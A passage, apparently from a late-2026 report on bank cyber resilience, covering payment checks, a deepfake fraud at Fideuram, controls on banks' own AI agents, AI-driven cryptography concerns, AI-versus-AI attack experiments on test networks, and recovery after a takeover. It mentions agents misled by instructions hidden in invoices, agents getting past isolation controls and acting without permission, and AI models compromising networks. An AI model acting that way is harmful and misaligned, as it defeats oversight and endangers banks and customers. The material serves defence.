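| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay for a new payee | Mark the payee as an existing one | Yes |
| Limits per payment and per day | Raise the limits | Yes |
| Dual control | Create or alter both approvals | Yes |
| Phone call to a known number | Change the number or divert the call | Only if staff take the number from the payment system |
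| Codes from separate devices | Deceive both employees or compromise their devices | No, if someone else manages the devices |
| Signing module | Send the order through the gateway | Yes, if the same account also controls the gateway |
| Correspondent bank's checks | Make the order resemble the bank's usual payments | No |

The theft succeeds only if all of these checks fail. If the delay, the limits and dual control each had a 10% chance of failing, and their failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

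But suppose the intruder also has a 2% chance of getting the administrator's account, which defeats all three at once. The chance that they all fail is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%,

about 21 times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A fourth check in the same system would barely help, because the 2% chance of losing the administrator's account would remain. If the bank put that fourth check on devices with a different administrator, and it also failed 10% of the time, the overall chance would fall to about 0.2%. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever losing one account is much more likely than several independent failures.

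A supplier can create the same problem. If a bank and its correspondent use the same screening software, one flaw in it could weaken checks at both. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) and the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warn about reliance on shared providers. Those warnings mostly concern service interruptions, but banks should look for the same dependencies in their payment checks.

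### What Swift requires

Swift introduced a customer security programme after the Bangladesh theft. It now has about 25 mandatory controls, including separating the Swift machines from the office network, restricting administrators' accounts, requiring more than a password to log in, and recording activity. Each bank declares every year whether it complies, and an independent assessor must support the declaration.

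These controls make it harder to reach a bank's Swift connection from an ordinary laptop, but they protect less well against a false order that starts in a legitimate business application and reaches the Swift machines through the normal route. The Indian attackers who altered business records and approvals worked roughly this way, although nothing published shows that their payments went over Swift.

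Swift also offers banks daily reports drawn from Swift's own records. A bank can compare these reports with its internal records, even if an intruder has altered the latter. The reports would have made it harder for the Bangladesh thieves to hide their orders, but they can't stop a payment that has already settled by the time they arrive.

There is little public evidence of how many thefts the programme has prevented. It didn't end such thefts, since thieves took about $10 million from Banco de Chile through false Swift payments in 2018. That is only one case, so the controls may still work when a bank applies them properly, but a yearly declaration can't confirm that they work every day.

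### The deception at Fideuram

Attackers can also trick people into giving real approvals. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of Fideuram's parent, Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest lender. The sender asked for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to save a deal abroad, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026).

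A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the request. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, citing two unnamed people quoted by Reuters, reports that the fraudsters had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Molesini asked the finance department to make the transfers, and it sent about €95 million, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

Fideuram later noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad, which helped it recover about €53 million, or 56%. The fraudsters moved around €36 million through several accounts and converted it into cryptocurrency, and that money is still missing. About €6 million is unaccounted for. If the €36 million figure is right and the rest was recovered, the recovered share is 62%.

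The fraudsters apparently didn't need to break into the bank's computers. A signing module would have signed these orders, and devices displaying the amount and payee would have shown what the chairman had requested. Dual control is designed to catch one dishonest employee or one stolen account. Because these instructions really came from the chairman, it offers much less protection when the second person checks only who sent them.

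The confirming phone call added no independent evidence either, since the fraudsters supplied both the request and its confirmation. Molesini could have called Messina on a number he already had. A bank can require such a call from everyone, including its most senior people, so that an employee doesn't have to decide whether to doubt the chairman. A compulsory wait would also have helped, because the fraudsters' story depended on urgency.

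Some people catch these frauds. In 2024 a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the company's chief executive. He asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up. But in 2025 fraudsters used a copy of an Italian minister's voice to persuade the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million, which he later got back. These cases show that a familiar voice is poor evidence of who is calling, but they can't show how often people are deceived, because failed attempts seldom make the news.

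### Limits on the bank's own agents

A bank's own AI agents may already have valid credentials, so barriers around the network do little to restrain them. An outsider can also mislead an agent by hiding instructions in an email or invoice that it reads. The Bank of England's committee noted in November that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to stop agents from acting in ways their developers and users didn't intend.

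The bank first needs an inventory of its agents, which should list who is responsible for each one, its model and supplier, the credentials it holds and the systems it can reach. Staff then know what to disconnect if an agent misbehaves. Employees may connect agents without telling anyone, so the bank also has to search for unfamiliar programs using its accounts.

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do while its misbehavior goes unnoticed. An agent that processes invoices could be allowed to read them and draft payments, but not to approve payments or add payees. If a malicious invoice deceives it, the result is a false draft payment. The payment system has to enforce this limit. Telling the agent not to approve payments is much weaker protection, because the agent may misunderstand the instruction or follow a contrary one in the invoice.

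Agents that look for flaws in the bank's software are hard to restrict because they need wide access to be useful. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations that use AI for this work to limit what it can do and access. A bank could run such an agent on a copy of the software without customer data or live credentials.

People can't approve everything that agents do. Breeden said in June that relying on a person to check every action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Suppose a bank has 100 agents, each taking one action every ten seconds. They would take 36,000 actions an hour. If each check took 30 seconds, the bank would need 300 people checking continuously. If only one action in 1,000 needed approval, one person could do the checks in 18 minutes of each hour.

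The bank therefore has to choose which actions are serious enough for a person to check. Sending money, changing permissions, deleting backups and turning off monitoring are obvious candidates. But an agent can also cause serious harm through many small actions. It could send $50 million as 10,000 refunds of $5,000, so the bank needs a limit on the total each agent can send as well as on each payment.

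The approver should see the original records and not just the agent's summary, which may repeat the agent's mistake. A second AI model can help check the agent's work, but the same malicious invoice may fool both if they are copies of the same model. There is little evidence yet on how well these controls work in banks. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, so a bank should test its controls instead of assuming they work.

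### Could AI break the encryption?

Passkeys, signing modules and many secure connections depend on public-key cryptography. A fundamental break in it could defeat many barriers at once, even if the bank had carefully separated their administrators. One widely used method, RSA-2048, relies on a 617-digit number made by multiplying two prime numbers. PYMNTS's *AI Math Breakthroughs Put Bank Encryption on Notice* explains that multiplying the primes takes an instant, but finding them from the result is so slow on today's computers that experts treat it as impossible.

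A powerful enough quantum computer could work backwards quickly, but nobody is known to have built one. The newer fear is that AI will find a mathematical shortcut. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an American AI company had cracked RSA-2048. Seers reported on 1 December, in *UK watchdog urges banks to prepare for AI-driven cryptography risks*, that the rumours appeared unfounded. Charlie Nunn, the chief executive of Lloyds, said his bank had seen no immediate security concerns from recent advances in AI-assisted mathematics.

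On 30 November, Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The discovery concerns the newer methods meant to replace RSA, not RSA itself. Two American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on such problems.

A group of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. At the sizes the standards use, the attack would need far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. Even so, Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident that the underlying mathematics will hold up over the long run.

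A warning that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December is harder to judge. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that, according to an American official, this was a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that on the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

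Both statements could be true, because a weakness might be too expensive to exploit today and still endanger information that has to stay secret for decades. Outsiders can't tell how serious the weakness is without the details. As of early December, no public evidence shows that AI lets anyone read a bank's encrypted messages or forge its signatures.

The Bank of England's concern grew within days. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank's Financial Stability Report of 26 November called "an orderly transition to quantum-resistant cryptography" the immediate priority for financial stability. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee gave quantum computing as the reason in its headline judgements, published the same day. On 1 December Katharine Braddick, who heads the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority, told MPs that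 decryption had been seen as a quantum risk but "now it seems it's a risk arising from frontier AI". She also asked banks and insurers to make contingency plans.

The Bank told lenders the next day to move faster, according to two people quoted in Seers and White's *Bank of England urged lenders to upgrade quantum security*. Under the existing British timetable, organisations should have a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The Bank wants the most systemically important firms to beat those dates. America's standards agency, NIST, announced on 3 December that it would speed up the retirement of older methods but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

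A bank must first find every place where it uses the older cryptographic methods, including inside suppliers' products, and then replace them, starting with the most important systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that some security hardware may be difficult or impossible to update, so organisations may have to buy new equipment. The NSA also wants systems that can switch methods again without a rebuild, which would protect a bank if someone found a serious flaw in one of the new standards.

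The cryptographers recommend moving to the new standards despite Anthropic's discovery. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that stopping the move would leave companies with methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Others recommend combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them.

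Secret data and signatures need protection for different lengths of time. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* explains that an attacker can record encrypted customer data today and read it years later. Upgrading the encryption later can't protect data that has already been recorded. A forged payment signature is useful only while banks still accept the old signature method. But the forgery could do more immediate damage, because an attacker who could produce the bank's signature elsewhere wouldn't need its signing module.

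The Bank of England's committee acknowledges that improving cyber defences, speeding up recovery and switching to new encryption will compete for the same skilled staff and managers' time. The thieves described so far deceived people, altered approvals and used stolen logins, and none is known to have broken a bank's encryption. A bank that can't do everything at once therefore has good reason to separate its payment checks first, while moving its most sensitive long-lived data to the new encryption without waiting for 2031.

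## Can defenders notice and stop an attack in time?

Defenders can stop an AI attacker if the network slows it down enough for them to act. In two sets of published experiments with AI attackers and AI defenders, a well-built network mattered more than quick detection. AISI's Zero Energy test had no skilled security team, so it is still unclear whether one could stop the newest models.

### How defenders notice an intruder

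Most detection starts with logs, the records that machines keep of logins, connections and programs. Software collects them in one place and raises an alert when they match a rule, such as 50 failed logins in a minute. An intruder with administrative control may delete logs, so a bank should keep copies on a system with different administrators. Logs also provide evidence of what an attacker did, independent of what it claims to have done. Booz Allen's *the offensive frontier ai as the attacker* describes a test that scored 18 AI models by what the network's logs proved each had done.

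Endpoint protection might stop a word processor that starts reading stored passwords. Other software learns what is normal for each user and raises an alert when something unusual happens, such as a payroll clerk's account copying server backups at 3 a.m. This software can expose a stolen login even if the intruder runs no malicious program, but an intruder who behaves much like the real user is harder to catch. When AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own cloud systems, its monitoring flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic from the copy.

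A decoy is an account, file or machine that nobody has a reason to use, so almost any use of it is suspicious. Suppose a network has 100 tempting accounts, five of them decoys. An intruder who tries 20 at random has a 68% chance of touching at least one decoy, while one who tries three has a 14% chance. Decoys therefore work best against attackers who try everything, as many AI agents do, though a careful agent might learn to recognise them.

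Staff in the security operations centre then decide whether an alert is real and how to respond, but they may not see the whole attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found that separate teams, too many different technologies and poor visibility into cloud services stop organisations from spotting attacks (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*).

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

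An accurate detector can still produce more false alarms than a team can check. Suppose a bank's systems record 10 million events a day, 10 of them caused by an intruder, and a detector classifies 99.9% of events correctly. It will probably flag all 10 of the intruder's actions, but it will also flag about 10,000 ordinary events, so only about one alert in 1,000 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the bank needs about 104 analysts working eight hours a day.

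For half of the alerts to be real, the detector can wrongly flag at most one ordinary event in a million. A bank could try to achieve this by acting only when two detectors agree. If each wrongly flags one ordinary event in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, there will be about 10 false alarms a day. But their mistakes usually aren't independent, because an administrator installing a new tool may trigger both. The bank will also miss more real attacks. If each detector catches 70% of an intruder's actions and their misses are independent, only 49% will trigger both.

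Defenders don't have to notice every action, though. If an intruder needs 15 steps and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each one, they have a 96% chance of noticing at least one. The chance is only 49% after three steps, so they may notice too late.

AI can help by sorting the alerts. A program that dismissed 99% of the false ones would leave about 100 a day for people to check. It might also dismiss real ones, particularly if an intruder can write misleading text into the logs it reads.

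### How much time do defenders have?

A barrier protects a bank only if an attacker needs longer to get through it than defenders need to notice and respond. Published measurements of these times are hard to compare because they start and stop at different points.

CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to their first move to another machine. The average for criminal attacks was 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 in 2024. This average covers only intruders who moved to another machine, and it doesn't measure how long they took to control the network.

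In the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, intruders had been inside for a median of 11 days when the victim found out. Victims seldom hire investigators for an intrusion they stopped within ten minutes, so the figure probably makes defenders look slower than they are.

| Measurement | Time | Starts | Ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike's average for 2025 | 29 minutes | First access | Move to a second machine |
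| Fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy | 5 hours 18 minutes | Start inside the network | Administrator's credential |
| Median GPT-6.2 Astra run | 15.4 hours | Start inside the network | Administrator's credential |
| Median GPT-6 Astra run | 42.6 hours | Start inside the network | Administrator's credential |
| Shinhan Bank, 2026 | 15 hours 26 minutes | Breach | Detection |
| KB Kookmin Bank, 2026 | Nearly 68 hours | Breach | Detection |
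| Mandiant's median for 2024 | 11 days | Break-in | Victim finds out |

A team has 29 minutes to notice an average criminal and cut him off before he reaches a second machine. If it notices him after 20 minutes, it has nine minutes to respond, which gives a person little time to investigate. The team may have much longer to keep an intruder from gaining administrative control. If it needs an hour to respond, it would have to notice the fastest Zero Energy run within 4 hours and 18 minutes, and the median GPT-6.2 Astra run within 14.4 hours.

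By that measure, Shinhan would have been too late to stop the median run, and KB Kookmin would have been too late to stop even GPT-6 Astra's median run. The comparison is rough, because the Korean attackers took data from secondary systems and didn't need administrative control of a hardened network. A team that responds faster than the average attacker will also still lose to unusually fast ones.

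An AI attacker that tried to avoid alarms would probably take longer than the models did on Zero Energy, where nobody was watching. The extra time would help defenders only if the attacker still left signs they could notice. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the NCSC believes attacks by the newest models would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

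*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compared an AI attacker's results on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The defender ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work.

The researchers began with two fairly simple networks and gave the attacker an hour to collect planted files called flags. Without a defender, the attacker took all six flags on a six-machine network and 20 of 30 on a 30-machine one. A defender on only one machine barely helped, as the attacker still took four of six flags on the small network and between 18 and 21 of 30 on the larger one. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker took none. A single defending agent with access to all the machines could achieve this at a cost of between $1 and $7.

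However, on the 30-machine network the defenders blocked so many connections that every server became unreachable. A bank that did this would stop the attack by shutting down its own services. The researchers' main claim is that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but this range excludes the weaker defences, against which the attacker captured up to 70% of the flags.

The researchers then used two more complex networks from a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. One represented a technology company and had about 20 machines. The other represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines in separate, firewalled networks. The defender received a map, administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start.

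On the technology company's network, the attacker won in 4 hours and 11 minutes without a defender and in 12 hours and 9 minutes against Claude Opus 4.6. The defender noticed the attack after about two hours but failed to stop it in the roughly ten hours that remained. The defender changed the passwords in the user directory but left the factory-set passwords on its monitoring system. The attacker got into that system and found one of the new passwords in its logs.

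The number of compromised machines fell from 11 to six. This is weak evidence that the defender helped, because the attacker also reached only six in an earlier run without a defender, when some workstations crashed. The delay may also be partly due to chance, because the researchers ran each combination of network and defender only once.

On the two-organisation network, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker kept trying for about six more hours and compromised nothing. The smaller defender also lost no machines on that network, but mainly because of the network's existing protections. It had mistakenly put its firewall rules on its own machine.

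Against the technology company's attacker, the smaller defender noticed the intrusion after about 20 minutes, much sooner than Claude Opus 4.6 had. It then failed to change the important passwords and, four hours in, locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took 11 machines, as many as in its best run without a defender.

### Why one network fell and the other held

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study on the same two networks, found that the attackers won on the technology company's network and almost always failed on the other. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five known hacking groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean). Each imitation attacked each network once against each defender, for 20 runs in all. Each run lasted about six hours, including the defender's 30-minute head start.

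| Network | Defender | Machines compromised in five runs | Time until the defender noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 to 8, average 4.6 | 21 minutes to 2 hours, never in one run |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 6 to 12, average 9.8 | 8 minutes to 2 hours, never in two runs |
| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 10 to 90 minutes |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | None in four runs, 2 in one | 16 minutes in one run, never in one, no usable time in three |

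At the technology company, one defender noticed the attack in eight minutes but still lost all 12 machines, including its own. In another run, the attacker controlled the whole domain within 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. On the two-organisation network, one defender also failed to notice its attacker, but the attacker made no progress.

Balassone and colleagues count all ten technology company runs as defeats and all ten of the others as successful defences or stalemates. The split is slightly less clear under their own criteria. They define a defeat as domain-level control or a spread to at least three machines, yet they count one run as a defeat in which the attacker compromised only two firewalls. In a run on the other network, the attacker also compromised two machines, but they count it as a marginal defence, partly because the break-in came after the defender's session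 had ended.

The study concludes that the layout of the network decided the outcome. The two-organisation network was better divided, and its firewalls kept attackers near the edge. But it also had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts, while the technology company had factory-set and reused passwords. A comparison of only two networks can't separate the effect of layout from that of passwords.

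The researchers' results suggest that passwords mattered a great deal. In eight of the ten technology company runs, attackers used factory-set passwords to take over the defender's tool for managing its machines. They could then send commands that looked like normal administration. A bank can change such passwords without AI, and the researchers found that doing so before the attack was the most useful thing any defender did.

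Defenders would probably take longer to detect a real attack than they did in these tests. None of the attackers hid its traffic or erased its tracks as an expert group might, and some made tens of thousands of password guesses. The defenders also had half an hour to prepare, while a real intruder may already be inside when a security team starts looking.

### Who may cut off a bank's systems?

A bank can respond faster if software isolates suspicious machines without waiting for a person. The NCSC recommends starting with the lowest-risk actions, which often only advise a person. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the agency has a framework for estimating how risky each action is. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders need more research on how to prove that an apparently low-risk action is safe enough to count as one.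 He thinks automated defence may struggle to keep up with AI attackers because attackers don't need to avoid breaking the victim's systems.

A bank could divide the authority roughly as follows.

| What the bank cuts off | Who authorises it | What a mistake costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One program or login session | Software | A few minutes of one person's work |
| One office laptop | Software | A few hours of one person's work |
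| An administrator's account | The analyst on duty | Delayed repairs, possibly during the attack |
| The payment gateway | A named manager on call | Late payments, and trouble for banks that expected them |
| Online banking | A named manager on call | Customers can't pay, and some may fear for their money |

The manager has to be reachable at night and at weekends, when the Indian attackers sometimes struck. It also helps to agree beforehand on what evidence is enough to act, so that nobody spends an hour seeking permission.

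ING's technology chief, Daniele Tonella, said the bank turns systems off "immediately" at the first suspicion, according to PYMNTS. This practice is unusually strict.

This policy makes sense if the chance of a real intrusion, multiplied by the loss a shutdown would prevent, exceeds the cost of the shutdown. Suppose closing online banking for three hours costs £3 million and stopping a real intruder saves £100 million. The bank should then close it whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 3%. In the earlier example, an alert from one detector was real about 0.1% of the time, far too rarely to justify a shutdown, but an alert from two independent detectors was real about half the time, which easily justifies one.

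ING therefore presumably needs more than one raw alert before it turns off an important system, because shutting down for every alert would keep the bank closed most of the time. Dividing its network also makes a shutdown less disruptive, since the bank can turn off a small part and keep the rest running. The time of day matters too, because losing a few hours does more harm when it makes the bank miss the deadline for settling its payments.

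Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warned that in critical systems the wrong defensive action "can be as disruptive as the attack itself", according to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*. His company sells security products, but the experiments support his warning. One defender in the five-group study caused five incidents by tightening security too aggressively, and others locked themselves out.

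Automatic shutdowns also give saboteurs a new method, because someone who can set off an alarm may be able to shut down a service without controlling it. A bank can limit this by capping how many machines software may isolate without a person's approval. It should also keep a separate way for its own staff to log in, so that a mistaken shutdown doesn't lock them out.

Cutting off an intruder too early can also be a mistake. If he has access to five machines and the team isolates one, he learns that someone has noticed him and may move faster or hide. Security teams therefore sometimes watch an intruder until they know everything he controls. Waiting is riskier against an AI agent that might reach the next machine within minutes, so a bank may have to isolate machines at once and look for the agent's other ways in afterwards.

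### Can the newest models outlast a security team?

The experiments with AI defenders used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, which on average completed only half the steps on AISI's The Last Ones range. GPT-6.2 Astra is far more capable, but it faced no active defenders on Zero Energy. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" a team that was watching and responding.

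After its April tests, AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. The endpoint protection Zorz describes on Zero Energy stopped neither Astra model, so a bank shouldn't assume that such software will be enough on its own.

GPT-6 Astra was much worse at Irregular's evasion exercises than at breaking in, which is some reason to expect a good team to do better. But the exercises don't show how quickly a real team would act on what it noticed, and an attacker can repeat a $168 attack often enough to wear a team out.

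Responding to incidents in which AI agents had acted without permission, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detection after the fact "will not be enough". He called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight as well, according to the NCSC. His remarks mainly concern the developers and users of AI, but they also apply to banks, because a bank can detect a theft and still be too late to stop the payment.

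A useful test would put the same model on the same network many times, with and without a security team, and end the run when the team removed the attacker. The network would need realistic daily activity, because an intruder is easy to spot when nobody else is working. The team shouldn't know when the attack will start. The testers would need several teams, because security teams differ widely and one team's success would be weak evidence that another bank could do the same. CISA's two simulated attacks on real organisations, for example, had very different results.

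## Can a bank keep working and recover after a takeover?

A bank can recover from a takeover if it has copies of its records that the intruder could not reach. Recovery might take a few days if the intruder controlled one part of the network, but probably weeks if the bank had to rebuild everything. Customers can't wait weeks for their wages, so the bank also needs a way to make urgent payments in the meantime.

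There is little public evidence of how long a large bank would take to rebuild its network, but other companies have had to rebuild theirs. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya wiped most of the computers of the Danish shipping company Maersk. Its chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The company nearly lost its user directory, because NotPetya had wiped almost all of the roughly 150 servers that held a copy. One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server. A bank with as many machines would probably need longer, because it would also have to make sure its customers' balances were right.

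### The order of recovery

Staff first cut the intruder off, since it could undo repairs to any machine it still controlled. Then they work out which records they can trust, and the answer may differ between programs and balances.

Suppose an intruder got in on 1 March and began altering balances on 10 March, and the bank noticed on 20 March. Any copy of a server made since 1 March may contain a way back in, so staff have to reinstall programs from older copies or from the makers' originals. But the balances are correct up to the night of 9 March, so staff can load those and re-enter 11 days of genuine transactions. Investigators may be unsure of both dates. If they date the break-in too late, they may reinstall the intruder's access along with the software.

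Staff rebuild the user directory and the administrators' machines first, because other systems rely on them to decide who may log in. They also have to issue new passwords and keys and close the security hole that let the intruder in. This may not be enough if the intruder has changed what applications are allowed to do, as the ConnectWise attackers did.

Next the bank compares its rebuilt ledger with the records that the central bank, Swift, the card networks and other banks keep of the payments they handled. But a transfer between two customers of the same bank may leave no record at any other institution, and a change to a loan balance leaves none. To check these, the bank has only its own logs and copies and any statements its customers have saved. This is a bigger problem for a large bank, because more of its customers pay each other.

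The bank can then reopen in stages, perhaps with low payment limits and a small group of customers at first. Other institutions have to agree to reconnect and will want evidence that the intruder is gone. Until they reconnect, the bank may have to improvise. After the 2023 ransomware attack on ICBC's American securities business, staff reportedly sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick.

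### BRED's partial shutdown

The French bank BRED Banque Populaire kept much of its service running after it shut down its website and app following an attack on 1 December 2026. According to Clubic's *Identité et IBAN de clients volés lors d'une cyberattaque contre la BRED*, cards still worked, and salaries and scheduled direct debits went through. BRED suspended only the transfers and payments that customers make through the app, so shops and small firms had to wait to pay their suppliers that way.

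The attackers took personal details belonging to less than 3% of BRED's customers, and some account numbers. Journal du Net's *La BRED suspend ses services en ligne après une attaque informatique* (2026) reports that the bank shut down its own online services to prevent fraudulent payments from customers' accounts. By 2 December it had found no losses or fraudulent transactions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *French bank hit by cyberattack* (2026). Clubic reports that BRED announced the gradual reopening of its app and online banking that evening.

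French banks had good reason to be cautious about transfers. Clubic reports that in early November, intruders at another bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, had ordered fraudulent transfers that cost it nearly €100 million. On 20 November, a third bank, Banque Delubac, blocked an attempted fraud but lost some customers' data. BRED rejected any comparison with Arkéa and would not discuss where its own attack came from. None of these reports attributes the attacks to AI.

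BRED closed the channel that a thief would most likely use and left open the payments that households depend on most. A bank can do this only if those services don't all run through the system it has to shut down. The case is much weaker evidence about recovery from a takeover, because there is no published evidence that the intruders altered BRED's ledger or that the bank had to rebuild it.

### Backups that an intruder can reach

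Many banks run a second data centre that copies every change from the first within seconds. This protects them well against a fire, but if an intruder deletes a million accounts in the first centre, the second will delete them too.

Older copies help only if the intruder can't get at them, and an intruder with an administrator's account can often delete backups as easily as the administrator can. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and more than half of those attempts succeeded. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, but the finding is plausible because attackers have a motive to target backups, since a victim with good ones has less reason to pay.

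Unnoticed changes to records are worse than deletion, since staff may not realise they need an older copy. If a bank keeps 30 nightly copies and an intruder has been altering records for 45 days, every copy contains false figures. Keeping some copies for a year would solve this, although the older the copy, the more transactions staff have to re-enter.

A nightly check can catch a balance that someone has simply overwritten, because each account's closing balance should equal its opening balance plus the day's recorded transactions. If the intruder also inserts a false transaction to match, the account will pass this check, and the bank can detect the change only by comparing its records with someone else's.

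Banks can protect a backup in two main ways. An intruder can't reach an offline backup without entering the building or waiting for staff to connect it. An unalterable backup stays connected to the network, but the storage system blocks any change or deletion before a set date. An unalterable backup is more convenient but more vulnerable, because someone who controls the storage system may be able to change its clock or close the whole account.

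American financial firms set up a non-profit organisation, Sheltered Harbor, to give banks a common standard for such copies. Each night a participating bank converts its essential customer account data to a standard format, encrypts it and puts it in a vault. The vault is separate from the bank's network and ordinary backups, and nobody can alter the data in it. If the bank fails to recover, another institution or a restoration service can load the data and give customers access to their balances.

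The standard format allows other software to read the vault's data if the bank's own software is broken. But a vault holds only the essential account records, so customers might be able to see their money and use some of it while mortgages and business services stayed unavailable. A vault also preserves any false records the bank puts into it, so banks have to check the data before storing it. They also have to practise restoring from the vault, since a copy that nobody has ever restored may turn out to be incomplete.

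### Two hours or the right answer

Payment and settlement systems have a much stricter recovery target than individual banks. Under international principles that central banks and securities regulators agreed in 2012, these systems should have their critical computers working again within two hours of a disruption and complete the day's settlement by the end of that day.

The two-hour recovery target suits a power cut better than an intrusion. If a system has 200 terabytes of data in a vault and can copy one gigabyte a second, copying alone would take about 56 hours. Finishing in two hours would require about 28 gigabytes a second. An operator who wants to restart within two hours therefore usually needs a second site that is already running with up-to-date data, but that is the copy an intruder is most likely to have corrupted.

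Under 2016 guidance on cyberattacks, operators should still aim to restart within two hours, but use their judgement so that a hasty restart doesn't spread the damage. A review published in 2022 found that a few operators still lacked adequate plans for meeting that target after a cyberattack. The target can be hard to meet even without an attacker. In February 2025, a fault in the euro area's settlement services lasted most of a working day.

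A bank should stay closed for another day of checks only if they reduce its expected losses by more than the day's closure costs. Suppose each day of closure costs £5 million, and reopening with the intruder still inside would cost £200 million. If one more day of checks cuts the chance that the intruder is still there from 20% to 10%, it saves an expected £20 million, so the bank should stay closed. If the following day would only cut the chance from 10% to 8%, it would save an expected £4 million, less than the cost of closure, so the bank should reopen. In practice, each extra day tends to cost more than the last, because customers run short of money and begin to doubt the bank.

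A bank can reduce the harm from waiting by preparing a small separate system for its most urgent payments. It can then pay wages and settle with other banks before it trusts the main system again.

### When many banks stop at once

Recovery is much harder when other banks are in trouble too. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same month is about 1 in 13 million. If instead all 100 depend on one supplier with a 1% chance of failing that month, there is a 1% chance that every bank stops at once. Both cases average one bank outage a month, so a supervisor who looked only at each bank's own record would see no difference.

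In July 2024, ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which supplies computer systems to small banks in India. The operator of India's retail payment systems disconnected C-Edge to protect everyone else, and nearly 300 banks lost access to those systems for about a day. These banks handled only around 0.5% of the country's payments, so the outage had little effect on the wider economy.

A faulty CrowdStrike update caused a far larger incident on 19 July 2024, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company sent out a file that made the software read past the end of a list, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

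CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the affected computers were crashing each time they started, often before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. The company said more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July, six days after the failure. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. One, from the insurance firm Parametrix, put banks' share at about $1.15 billion. These losses are modelled, not reported by the companies.

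An attack through the same route could take longer to repair. In July 2024, everyone soon knew the cause, the data on the machines was intact, and nobody was trying to obstruct the repairs. In an attack, each bank would have to find out whether its records were still intact, and many would want help from the same few specialist firms in the same week.

IMF economists Adrian and colleagues worry most about such simultaneous breaches, and add that banks and authorities may not know where the most important shared dependencies are. The EU now requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. But the register may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and open-source components, according to the ESRB, and some firms are exempt.

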